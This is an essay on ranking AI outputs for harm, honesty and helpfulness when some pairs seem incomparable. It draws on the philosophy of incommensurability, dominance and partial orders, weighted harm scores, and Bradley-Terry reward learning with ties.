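# Comparing AI outputs and models on harm, honesty and helpfulness when some pairs cannot be ranked

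## What does it mean that two outputs cannot be ranked?

Evaluating AI outputs means judging what an AI system produces against a stated property, such as how harmful, honest or helpful it is. An output is the system's response or action for one prompt or task, and the model is the system itself. Developers evaluate outputs to train a model to produce better ones and to compare models with each other. Nearly all current methods assume that any output is more harmful than, less harmful than, or exactly as harmful as any other.

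Philosophers of value have long doubted that, for every pair of things, either one is better or the two are equal. *Incommensurable Values* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Joseph Raz's 1986 example of someone who must choose between careers in law and as a clarinet player, and would succeed in either. It seems wrong to call either career better, and also wrong to call them exactly equal. The same may be true of two AI outputs. Suppose one leaves out a warning that could keep a reader out of hospital, and the other gives correct medical advice but insults the reader's ethnic group. It is far from obvious that one must be more harmful than the other, or that they must be equally harmful.

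### How evaluators judge outputs today

The three usual criteria come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an AI as "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose the words because they are simple and memorable, and they warned that the best behaviour will involve a compromise between them. Their notes on "harmless" cover different kinds of failing. An AI should not be offensive or discriminatory, should refuse to assist in dangerous acts, and should take care when it gives sensitive or consequential advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 still gives a "harmless response rate".

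Evaluators apply such criteria in a few standard formats. On a rating scale, a judge gives each output a number. With pass/fail labels, the judge marks each output acceptable or unacceptable. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks which of two outputs is better or worse in a stated respect. The judge may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preference data, while scoring one output at a time suits uses that need an absolute verdict, such as grading a student's work.

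A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring what a model does on them. It usually combines many separate judgements into one rate per model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, uses a "safe completion rate" for its benchmarks of difficult prompts, based on whether the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies.

None of these formats has an obvious place for the answer "neither is better, and they are not equal". In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the sample scoring prompt has an AI judge rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity" and return a single integer. The prompt contains no rule for combining the three criteria into one number. Pairwise formats are stricter still. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise judging as a function that takes an instruction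 and two responses, m and n, and returns a choice s ∈ {m, n}, with no third value.

The test data also consist of ranked pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested AI judges on eight pairwise benchmarks, including the helpful-honest-harmless set from Askell and colleagues. Every item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so any pair that nobody could rank was either left out or given a ranking anyway. The evaluation in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) does track how often an AI judge decides between two candidates, but its overall pairwise accuracy counts a tie as an error, just as it does an invalid answer.

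*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply preference data generally have to pick one alternative and cannot report that the two are incomparable. It concludes that current alignment procedure is flawed from the start. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes the problem more exactly. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, the record of that choice does not show whether they preferred Lisbon or had no preference. That seems right, but it is less clear that the whole procedure is flawed, since that depends on how often such pairs occur and how much they matter.

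### Four answers to one question

Suppose a person asks an AI assistant whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a medicine they already use. Evaluators rate four answers on two dimensions of harm, physical danger and demeaning content. Each scale runs from 0 to 10, and higher is worse. Suppose also that everyone accepts the ratings.

| Output | What the answer does | Physical danger | Demeaning content |
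|---|---|---|---|
| A | Omits a warning about a drug interaction | 6 | 1 |
| A+ | Same as A, with a partial caution added | 5 | 1 |
| B | Gives sound advice, with a demeaning stereotype | 2 | 5 |
| C | Has both faults, in worse form | 7 | 6 |

C is worse than A on both dimensions, so an evaluator can call it more harmful without deciding how much danger matters relative to demeaning content. One output dominates another when it is rated at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so C dominates A. With danger listed first and demeaning content second, (x₁, x₂) dominates (y₁, y₂) when x₁ ≥ y₁, x₂ ≥ y₂ and at least one of the inequalities is strict. Higher ratings mean more harm in this example, so the dominant output is the more harmful one, although "dominant" usually suggests superiority.

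Four outputs make six pairs, and dominance ranks four of them. C dominates A, A+ and B, and A dominates A+ because it is one point more dangerous and equally demeaning. Dominance does not rank B against either A or A+. A is more dangerous than B (6 against 2) but less demeaning (1 against 5), and the partial caution in A+ only narrows the gap in danger to 5 against 2. These two are unranked pairs, a term that covers any pair that an evaluation does not rank, whatever the reason.

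Developers already report that one whole model dominates another, usually calling this a "Pareto improvement". OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over its predecessors, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, in how safely it handles harmful requests and how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to the case of A and B. In tests with multi-turn conversations, Anthropic found that the model had improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

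Dominance is a partial order, which is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. A ranking is consistent if no output ranks above itself and the ranking is transitive, meaning that if x is more harmful than y, and y is more harmful than z, then x is more harmful than z. For example, C dominates A and A dominates A+, so C must also dominate A+, and it does (7 against 5, and 6 against 1).

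In a complete ranking, every pair of outputs is either tied or has one output above the other. To turn the dominance ranking of the four outputs into a complete one, an evaluator has to put B in one of five places: above A, level with A, between A and A+, level with A+, or below A+. All five are consistent with the dominance ranking. If the evaluator uses a single harm score, B's place depends on the weight they give to each dimension.

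Saying that A and B are equally harmful is quite a strong claim, though it can look like a way of not taking sides. Two outputs tie in harm only when they are exactly equally harmful, so any slight improvement to one of them breaks the tie. If A and B tie, then A+, which is less harmful than A, must also be less harmful than B. But an evaluator who can't say which of A and B is more harmful will very likely be unable to rank A+ and B either, and in that case the evaluator never judged A and B to be equal. Philosophers have built an argument for incomparability, the small-improvement argument, on this pattern. Outputs that share a pass/fail label aren't necessarily tied either, since A and A+ may both fail a safety policy even though A+ is less harmful.

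Two outputs are incomparable in harm when neither is more harmful than the other and they are not equally harmful. Calling them incomparable is a stronger claim than calling them unranked, since evaluators may leave a pair unranked because they lack information, because they disagree, or because the word "harmful" is too vague to settle the case. The ratings show that dominance does not rank A against B, but not that A and B are incomparable.

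### More harmful in what respect?

The four outputs can be completely ranked on physical danger alone, with no ties: C, A, A+, B. They can also be completely ranked on demeaning content alone, with C at the top, B next, and A and A+ tied at the bottom. Some pairs cannot be ranked only when the outputs are compared on overall harm.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that two things are comparable or incomparable only with respect to some "covering consideration", her term for whatever the comparison is about. Chalk and cheese, for example, can be compared on taste. The claim "A and B cannot be ranked" is therefore incomplete until it includes a respect, such as "for harm overall". The same pair may be easy to rank for danger.

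Two judges who disagree about which output is "better" may have answered different questions, one about safety and the other about tone. In that case, their disagreement is not evidence that the outputs are incomparable. The respect in which two things are compared must also apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the number four and the colour blue, which do not compare in tastiness, and calls such pairs "noncomparable". A judge asked which of two random strings of digits is more honest would be in much the same position.

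Merging helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one criterion would not settle how to rank A and B, because a single criterion can still have several dimensions, and merging does not determine how they combine. Askell and colleagues suggest something like this merger in an appendix. If suffering harm is never in a person's interest, and withholding what is in their interest is always harmful, then helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to a single condition and, on their account, so does honesty. Conflicts between the three criteria would then be superficial, at least where only one person's interests are at stake. But A and B already fall under one criterion. The missing warning is a failure of care with consequential advice, the stereotype is a failure to avoid discrimination, and both are failures of harmlessness.

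### A missing unit is not a missing ranking

Values are incommensurable when they lack a common unit of measurement, but this does not rule out ranking them. The idea goes back to Greek geometry. No unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Chang makes the same point about justice and mercy. Plausibly, no unit measures both, but a state's policy of proportional punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

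The same holds for AI outputs, as two more answers to the painkiller question show. One confidently recommends a lethal dose in polite language and rates (10, 0). The other gives correct advice with a faintly condescending phrase and rates (0, 1). Neither answer dominates the other, and nobody has a unit that converts danger into insult, even though both scales run from 0 to 10. Yet almost everyone would readily call the lethal dose far more harmful, so the outputs are easy to rank even though the values are incommensurable. Incomparability does imply incommensurability, as Chang notes. If two outputs are incomparable in harm, no common unit can measure the harm of both, because such a unit would provide a comparison.

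Values can lack a common measure even if every pair of options can be ranked. If people could rank every pair in a finite list consistently, anyone could number the options from worst to best. Those numbers would form a utility function, which assigns every option a number, and would represent the ranking without measuring how much better one option is than the next. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin the claim that liberty, equality, honesty and other basic values have no common measure, and infers that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. That inference also needs the premise that some pairs of options cannot be ranked.

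The paper makes a stronger case when it denies that there are correct weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wiggins conceives of two values as incommensurable when there is no general way to trade them off across all situations. Danger and insult may well be incommensurable in this sense. Each conflict between them could still have a right answer, as the lethal dose case does, even if no fixed weights give the right answer in every case.

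The terms are not settled in the literature. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Until recently, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommended "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale, which measures how much better one thing is than another. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) revised the entry, which now applies the word to pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good. This is the sense of "incomparable" above. Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly, because she believes in a fourth relation, parity, in which two items are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

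### Three ways to handle the pair

Evaluators can handle a pair like A and B in three ways. They can give every output a single score, which ranks or ties every pair and so commits them to some way of trading danger against insult. They can use a partial order, which keeps the rankings they can defend and leaves the other pairs unranked. Or they can treat "harmful" as a graded predicate, a word that applies to a greater or lesser extent and has a comparative form ("more harmful than"), and work out whether and how its dimensions determine that comparative.

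## Is an unranked pair incomparable, tied, vague or merely unknown?

Which of these three ways suits A and B depends partly on why they are hard to rank. Philosophers have argued about the possible reasons, mostly using careers, artists and cathedrals as examples, and much of the debate starts from one short argument.

### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to work on preferences in the 1950s, including a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. Raz, Derek Parfit and others later applied it to values. For the painkiller answers an improvement is a reduction in harm, and the argument goes like this:

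1. A is not more harmful than B, and B is not more harmful than A.
2. A+ is less harmful than A.
3. A+ is not less harmful than B.
4. Suppose A and B are equally harmful. Then A+, which is less harmful than A, must also be less harmful than B.
5. That contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally harmful.
6. So A is neither more harmful than B, nor less harmful, nor equally harmful.
7. If two outputs are comparable in harm, one of those three relations holds between them.
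8. So A and B are incomparable in harm.

Dominance supports step 2, but steps 1 and 3 are judgements that the ratings do not prove.

Raz accepts the whole argument. Chang accepts steps 1 to 6 but rejects step 7. John Broome thinks the comparison is vague, so that steps 1 and 3 are neither true nor false. Anyone who thinks a ranking exists but is unknown must say that step 1 or step 3 is false, without being able to say which.

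Someone who thinks A and B tie has to reject step 3 and accept that a partial caution, worth one point of danger, is enough to make A+ less harmful than B. Few people who found the original pair difficult will want to say that. Another way to defend a tie is to hold that values are "clumpy". On this view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, values sort items into clumps, and items that seem hard to rank may turn out to be equally good. An evaluator could then deny step 2 and put A, A+ and B in the same clump. That makes sense for a scale with three grades of severity, but it is much less convincing for harm itself, because A+ is less dangerous than A.

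Step 4 depends on transitivity, extended to cover equality. In *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023), Raleigh points out that the argument can be reversed to reject transitivity instead. If completeness holds, so that one of the three relations always applies, and neither A nor A+ is more or less harmful than B, then both are exactly as harmful as B. But A+ is less harmful than A, so transitivity fails. Raleigh concludes that the argument is no use without an independent reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. For harm there is quite a good reason, since "exactly as harmful" would not mean much if two outputs could each be exactly as harmful as B and still differ in harm from each other.

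### Incomparability

Raz distinguishes incomparability from what he calls the indeterminacy of value, where it is neither true nor false that one option is better or that the two are equally good. He attributes this indeterminacy to the general indeterminacy of language. So he thinks some comparisons fail even when the words are clear enough.

Raz also has a reason for expecting such failures that does not depend on small improvements. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would naturally be indignant. Raz's explanation is that part of being a companion is refusing to treat companionship and money as comparable. He does not mean that companionship is worth more, since people who chose the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability relative to the social conventions people take part in. An evaluator could make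 a similar argument about dignity and physical safety, but Chang's objection would apply there too, since A and B might then be incomparable for one evaluator and not for another.

Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, objects that the view makes a debate about Pushkin's poetry and Tolstoy's prose as absurd as comparing the sound of a theremin with the colour of an African violet. That seems a little unfair, because Raz can allow that B is comparable with C, and with a much more dangerous version of A, and is incomparable only with outputs in some middle range.

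### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, defends parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. One of her examples is Mozart and Michelangelo, who she thinks are "on a par" in creativity. Parfit and James Griffin had a related idea, "rough equality". Parfit imagines a literary prize whose judges cannot choose between a poet and a novelist. Even if a second poet is slightly better than the first, it does not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist.

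Chang's chaining argument, which Elson (2014) sets out step by step in *Heaps and Chains*, is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable even though none of the three usual relations holds between them. It starts with Talentlessi, an awful sculptor whom anyone can rank below Mozart. Small improvements, made in one respect at a time, produce a chain of better sculptors that ends with one as creative as Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that any one of these small changes could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If none of them can, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo, and the relation between them must be a fourth one.

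We can build the same chain for the painkiller answers. It starts with a version of A that omits a warning about a deadly interaction. This version is rated (10, 1) and is plainly more harmful than B. Each step lowers the danger rating by a tenth of a point, so the chain reaches A at (6, 1) after forty steps. If no single step can destroy comparability with B, A must be comparable with B.

Elson objects that this looks like a sorites argument. One such argument is that someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with £1 million is not rich. These arguments fail when they rely on a vague word. Chang anticipated this objection and argued that hard cases differ from borderline cases of "better", "worse" and "equal". Elson replies that "comparable" could itself be vague. Perhaps A is definitely incomparable with B, the (10, 1) version is definitely comparable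 with B, and the border between them is blurred. Each small step would then seem harmless for the same reason that adding one pound does. If the border is sharp, one small step does destroy comparability, contrary to Chang's premise. In either case, the chain of small steps does not support Chang's conclusion.

Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have proved that the chaining argument is a fallacy. We know that the argument about money went wrong because everyone agrees that a millionaire is rich, but we cannot assume that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, since that is the point in dispute. Parity remains possible, but the chaining argument does not establish it.

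Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested a definition of parity that is easier to apply to raters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, two items are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. One rater could then prefer output A and another output B without either being mistaken. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals cannot represent parity. If she is right, giving each output a range of scores and letting the ranges overlap would not capture such pairs.

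### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, studies chains like the one that runs from (10, 1) down to A. Suppose B stays fixed and the chain continues until the danger reaches 0. The versions at the top are more harmful than B. Once the danger falls to 2, B dominates, so B is more harmful than every version from there down. In between, there may be a zone where neither B nor the version compared with it seems more harmful. If the zone holds a single version, Broome takes that version to be exactly as harmful as B. If it holds several, none of them can tie with B, because a tie with one would make each of the others either more or less harmful than B.

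Broome then distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy inside the zone. Under "hard indeterminacy", the statements "the version is more harmful than B" and "B is more harmful than the version" are both false. Under "soft indeterminacy", they are neither true nor false, as "he is bald" may be for a man with thinning hair.

Broome's case against hard indeterminacy relies on the collapsing principle. For any property F that comes in degrees, if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y. Broome defends the principle with an example from Canberra, which names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye. The claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, but the opposite claim, in favour of Exe, is not. It would be quite wrong to give the suburb to Wye, and Broome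 thinks this could only be so obvious if Exe were the greater Australian.

Suppose that the zone is hard but has blurred edges, and take a version of A near the upper edge. It is false that B is more harmful than this version. Because the edge is blurred, it is neither true nor false that the version is more harmful than B. But the collapsing principle then implies that the version is more harmful than B, so the edge is not blurred there. A hard zone must therefore have sharp edges. At some exact level of danger, "more harmful than B" would switch from true to false, and nobody could detect where. Broome finds that implausible and concludes that "better than" and other ordinary comparatives are soft. He admits that a soft zone also has a sharp edge, where the statement stops being true and becomes neither true nor false, but he accepts this as the lesser problem.

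Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the collapsing principle dubious. His counterexample, quoted in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), involves two alarm clocks that are identical except that one is waterproof. Because alarm clocks rarely get wet, it may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes one better, but being waterproof certainly does not make one worse. The collapsing principle then implies that the waterproof clock is better, which rules out the indeterminacy. Broome replies that it cannot be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value.

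That reply looks weak for harm. Suppose two answers about painkillers are identical except that one contains a mild swear word. The swearing surely does not reduce harm, but it could well be indeterminate whether it is a harm at all. Constantinescu describes this kind of vagueness in words such as "religious", where it may be unclear whether attending rituals counts towards being religious. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker collapsing principle to avoid the usual counterexamples, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how a formal model can contain both vagueness and incommensurability. So Broome has probably not shown that vagueness rules out incomparability.

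The vagueness view can survive without the principle, and Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends it that way. Its main attraction is that it explains the pattern of judgements without any new relation. On the supervaluation theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Suppose that each acceptable way of making "harmful" precise assigns weights to danger and demeaning content, and consider three of them:

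| Weights | A | A+ | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7 | 6 | 7 | A and B tie, and A+ is less harmful than B |
| Danger counts double | 13 | 11 | 9 | A and A+ are both more harmful than B |
| Demeaning content counts double | 8 | 7 | 12 | A and A+ are both less harmful than B |

Steps 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are not both true on any of the three weightings. Step 3 fails with equal weights, and step 1 fails with the other two weightings. Yet no single ranking of A and B is true on all three, which is why an evaluator hesitates. Broome acknowledges that the theory has an odd consequence. It is true that A is either more harmful than B, less harmful or equally harmful, although none of the three is true by itself.

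A defender of hard indeterminacy could say that one output is more harmful than another only if the first dominates the second. Broome considers a similar view about people's welfare, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. He imagines some good fortune that could go either to someone who would barely notice it or to someone it would lift out of poverty. It would plainly be better if the poor person got it, so some weighing must be possible, and once we allow weighing there will be borderline cases. The example of the lethal dose and the condescending phrase raises the same problem for anyone who reduces harm to dominance.

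Chang objects to Broome on different grounds, arguing that small changes do not always produce a neat chain. A slight change to a career can bring in an aspect of its value that was not relevant before. The partial caution in A+ might do this if it gave readers false reassurance, and A+ would then differ from A in more than its danger rating. But the chaining argument also depends on a chain of small changes, even if only in one favourable case.

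### Why the argument cannot decide between them

In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) claims that the argument does not establish strict incomparability, because it does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague comparatives. Gustafsson (2013) also holds that some of the argument's comparisons may be indeterminate.

The difficulty is clearest in step 1. "A is not more harmful than B" could mean that the claim "A is more harmful" is false, or only that it is not true. If the claim is neither true nor false, only the second, weaker reading is correct. The argument is still valid on that reading, but it shows only that none of the three relations definitely holds, which Broome already accepts. An evaluator who declines to call A more harmful has not said which reading they mean, and may not know. I think Espinoza is right about this, so hesitation over A,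 A+ and B is poor evidence for incomparability as opposed to vagueness.

### A ranking that nobody knows

Donald Regan argues that if two things are specified well enough for a comparison to make sense, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. If he is right, every unranked pair has a ranking that the evaluator doesn't know.

The missing knowledge is often an ordinary fact, such as how often a drug interaction puts people in hospital, which a pharmacologist could tell the evaluator. But everyone accepts the ratings of A and B, so the missing knowledge here cannot be a fact of that kind.

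*The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* (Flanigan and Halstead, 2018) is about epistemicism, the view that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. On this view, there is a precise number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If "more harmful than" works like this, exactly one version of A in Broome's chain is as harmful as B, and every other version is either more harmful or less harmful than B, though nobody can find out which version ties with B. Flanigan and Halstead argue that if epistemicism is true and the hard cases are borderline cases of vague words, then the items in those cases are comparable. They do not defend epistemicism.

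An epistemicist could believe in a zone of incomparability whose edges nobody can locate. Flanigan and Halstead argue against that with pairs that straddle the boundary of a word. For example, one output might be barely harmful and another, very different output just short of harmful. The first must be more harmful than the second, so the pair has a ranking, even though it would look just as hard to rank as A and B. The same reasoning counts against parity for anyone who accepts exact boundaries.

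Many people don't believe the epistemicist claim that vague words have sharp boundaries we can't detect. Broome says he cannot believe that redness has one. Flanigan and Halstead reply that their rivals' views have sharp boundaries too. Broome's has one where "better" stops being true, and Chang's has one where "better" gives way to "on a par". The reply is fair, but it shows that the views share a problem, not that epistemicism is correct.

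### Disagreement between evaluators

A panel may fail to rank a pair even when every member ranks it without hesitation. Suppose one rater counts danger double and another counts demeaning content double. The first rater's order, from most to least harmful, is C, A, A+, B, and the second's is C, B, A, A+. Both rankings are complete, but the panel splits evenly on A and B, and on A+ and B.

Piggins and Salles (2007) distinguish indeterminacy in one person's preferences from indeterminacy in a social ranking, and evaluators need the same distinction. When two raters split evenly on whether output A or output B is more harmful, the totals are the same whether both were confident or both tossed a coin. The totals also don't show whether the pair has one correct ranking. If it does, at least one of the confident raters is wrong. If A and B are on a par, neither rater has to be wrong. If "harmful"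 is vague, each may have made it precise in a different, acceptable way.

### What tests could tell an evaluator

The table shows what evaluators could expect to see under each diagnosis if raters are allowed to answer freely and understand the distinctions. It does not describe how real raters behave, especially when they are forced to choose.

| Diagnosis | A slightly improved | More information | A sharper definition of "harmful" | More raters |
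|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | A+ is at once less harmful than B | No change if the ratings were right | No change unless it alters the weights | They agree that A and B are equal |
| Incomparability | Usually still unranked | No change | Ranks the pair only by changing the meaning | They agree that no ranking or tie holds |
| Parity | Usually still unranked | No change | Ranks the pair only by changing the meaning | They may prefer different outputs without error |
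| Vagueness | Usually still unranked | No change | Ranks or ties the pair, depending on the definition | They hesitate or give scattered answers |
| Missing facts | Usually still unranked | Ranks or ties the pair | No change | They help if some of them know more |
| Unknowable ranking | Usually still unranked | No change | Gives an answer, perhaps not the true one | They hesitate or give scattered answers |
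| Disagreement | A few raters may switch sides | No change if raters share the facts | Settles the pair if raters adopt it | They form stable, confident camps |

Slightly improving A is a good test of whether it ties with B, as long as the rater can see that the improved version, A+, is less harmful than A. Otherwise, an unchanged comparison with B proves nothing. Missing facts are also fairly easy to identify if supplying them makes the pair rankable. If new facts make no difference, the result is weaker evidence, because another fact might still make the pair rankable. Evaluators can detect disagreement that a pooled vote would hide by asking each rater about the same pair more than once and recording how confident they are.

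Sharpening a definition doesn't reliably show whether a pair is vague or incomparable. If a developer's guidelines state that physical danger counts double, raters who follow them will put A above B in either case. Broome could say that the guidelines made a vague word precise, Raz could say that they replaced it with a different one, and the raters' answers would not show who was right.

The definition may also have clarified something other than "more harmful than". Constantinescu gives the example of a man who is taller than his friend only if the mole on top of his head counts as part of him. "Taller than" is precise, but it is unclear where the man ends. An evaluator has the same problem when it is unclear whether a linked page or hidden reasoning is part of the output. Deciding this may let the evaluator rank the pair without making "harmful" any more precise.

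None of the four tests reliably distinguishes incomparability from parity, because Raz and Chang agree on the first six steps of the small-improvement argument and disagree about whether a fourth relation exists. It is no easier to tell vagueness from an unknowable ranking, because they differ only in whether there is an exact boundary, and nobody could ever find one.

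## What does a single harm score assume, and what does it hide?

An evaluator who cannot tell why answers A and B are hard to rank may still have to give each a harm score. Either one score will be higher or the two will be equal, so a reader will conclude that one answer is more harmful or that they are tied.

### Which rankings a number can represent

A score s exactly represents a harm ranking when, for every two outputs x and y, x is at least as harmful as y if and only if s(x) ≥ s(y). Any two numbers can be compared, so a ranking with an exact score must be complete, meaning that at least one of any two outputs is at least as harmful as the other. A ranking that leaves A and B unranked therefore has no exact score. Bosi and Zuanon likewise note that no single function can fully represent incomplete preferences. A ranking with an exact score must also be transitive, because s(x) ≥ s(y)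 and s(y) ≥ s(z) imply s(x) ≥ s(z).

Numbering the places in any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list gives a score that reproduces the ranking exactly. This works even if an evaluator gives danger absolute priority and uses demeaning content only to break ties. If both are rated in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 11 × danger + demeaning content reproduces that ranking, because ten points of demeaning content add less to the score than one point of danger. No single score could do this if both ratings were continuous, but real ratings have finitely many steps.

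A score can still be useful for an incomplete ranking if it meets a weaker condition: whenever x is more harmful than y, s(x) > s(y), and whenever they are equally harmful, s(x) = s(y). Economists call this a Richter-Peleg representation. The converse need not hold, so a higher score does not show that an output is more harmful. *Existence of Richter-Peleg representation* (2025) notes that such scores still help with optimisation. No output can be less harmful than the one with the lowest harm score, because it would then have an even lower score. Work on incomplete preferences goes back to Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which developed a counterpart to standard expected utility theory without assuming that people can compare every pair of options.

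The simplest score of this kind needs no weights. Each output gets one point for every output it dominates, so C gets 3, A gets 1, and A+ and B get 0. These scores are consistent with all four dominance rankings, but they also put A above B and tie A+ with B, neither of which follows from dominance. A scores higher than B only because the list includes a slightly safer version of A. If the evaluator added a slightly less demeaning version of B, rated (2, 4), B would also get a point and tie with A. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparisons follow from dominance and which come only from the scoring rule.

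### Weighing danger against insult

Evaluators more often use a weighted sum. If physical danger has weight w and demeaning content has weight 1 − w, an output rated (d, m) scores wd + (1 − w)m. For the painkiller answers this gives:

- A: 6w + (1 − w) = 1 + 5w
- A+: 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w
- B: 2w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 3w
- C: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w

The sum preserves all four dominance rankings as long as w is strictly between 0 and 1, but B's rank depends on w. B ties with A when 1 + 5w = 5 − 3w, which gives w = 0.5, and with A+ when 1 + 4w = 5 − 3w, which gives w = 4/7, or about 0.57.

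| Weight on danger | A | A+ | B | Place of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 | More harmful than A |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Level with A |
| 0.55 | 3.75 | 3.2 | 3.35 | Between A and A+ |
| 4/7 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.29 | Level with A+ |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | Less harmful than A+ |

These are the five positions for B that are consistent with dominance, and each weight puts B in one of them. Raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 moves B from worst of the three to best, with no change in the ratings.

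The weight also fixes an exchange rate, so one point of danger counts as much as w/(1 − w) points of demeaning content, or 1.5 points when w = 0.6. This rate is the same everywhere on the scale and for every question. Anyone who agrees with Wiggins that two values may have no general rate of exchange has a reason to reject the weighted sum.

The weighted sum also assumes that the ratings are evenly spaced, so that the step from 2 to 3 in danger is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Raters who can put outputs in order of danger have not shown that their steps are equal. Suppose the evaluator relabels the danger scale by squaring each rating and dividing by 10, so that 6, 5 and 2 become 3.6, 2.5 and 0.4. The outputs keep their order on danger, and dominance ranks exactly the same pairs. But at w = 0.5, A and B no longer tie, because A now scores 2.3 and B scores 2.7.

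### Turning votes into scores

When judges compare outputs in pairs, developers often turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which explains the votes by one hidden number per output. If h(x) is the hidden harm score of output x, the model gives:

P(a judge calls x more harmful than y) = exp(h(x)) / (exp(h(x)) + exp(h(y)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If raters call x more harmful in a share p of the votes, the difference that fits that pair is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is about 1 when p is 73% and 0 when p is 50%.

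If raters split 50–50 on A and B, the fitted difference is 0, so A and B count as equally harmful. The result is the same whether the raters saw a tie, disagreed firmly, or could not rank the pair and picked an answer to get to the next question.

The model cannot give A, B and A+ scores that fit the votes of the earlier panel. That panel splits evenly on A and B, and on A+ and B, because half of its raters count danger double and the other half count demeaning content double. But all the raters agree that A is more harmful than A+. The even splits require all three outputs to have the same score, while the unanimous vote requires A to have a higher score than A+.

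With the same number of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and A+. These scores predict that 68% of raters would call A more harmful than B, 68% would call B more harmful than A+, and 82% would call A more harmful than A+. The actual shares are 50%, 50% and 100%. An evaluator who compared the predictions with the votes would notice the poor fit, but a reader who saw only the scores would see a ranking that no rater on the panel holds.

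### When raters cannot answer "tie"

Developers also use the Bradley-Terry model for reward learning. They fit it to people's choices between outputs, and then train an AI system to produce outputs with high fitted scores, or rewards. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, object that labellers usually have only two options for each pair. They adopt an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which adds ties. For two outputs with rewards r₁ and r₂:

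P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + θ exp(r₂))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) exp(r₁) exp(r₂) / [(exp(r₁) + θ exp(r₂))(θ exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))]

The number θ is at least 1 and sets how readily people call a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If two outputs have equal rewards, the probability of a tie is one third at θ = 2 and two thirds at θ = 5.

Now suppose that labellers behave as this model describes, but the form has no tie option, so they settle each tie by tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit will then underestimate every real difference in reward. If the true difference is Δ, the fitted one is:

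Δ + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ))]

For example, take θ = 5 and a true difference of 1. Labellers would prefer the better output 35% of the time, prefer the worse one 7% of the time and call a tie the other 58%. After the coin tosses, the better output has 64% of the votes, which gives a fitted difference of 0.58 instead of 1. The better output still ranks higher, so only the size of the gap is wrong.

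The experiments support this but are fairly limited. In a simulation with known rewards, fitting the ties brought the estimated differences an average of 0.02 to 0.04 closer to the truth. On Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a correction for the shrinkage raised a very small model's accuracy on unseen pairs from 53% to 60%. Liu and colleagues had no ties from human labellers, so they asked two AI models whether the responses in each pair were "equally good". Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as ties and the other labelled 3,553.

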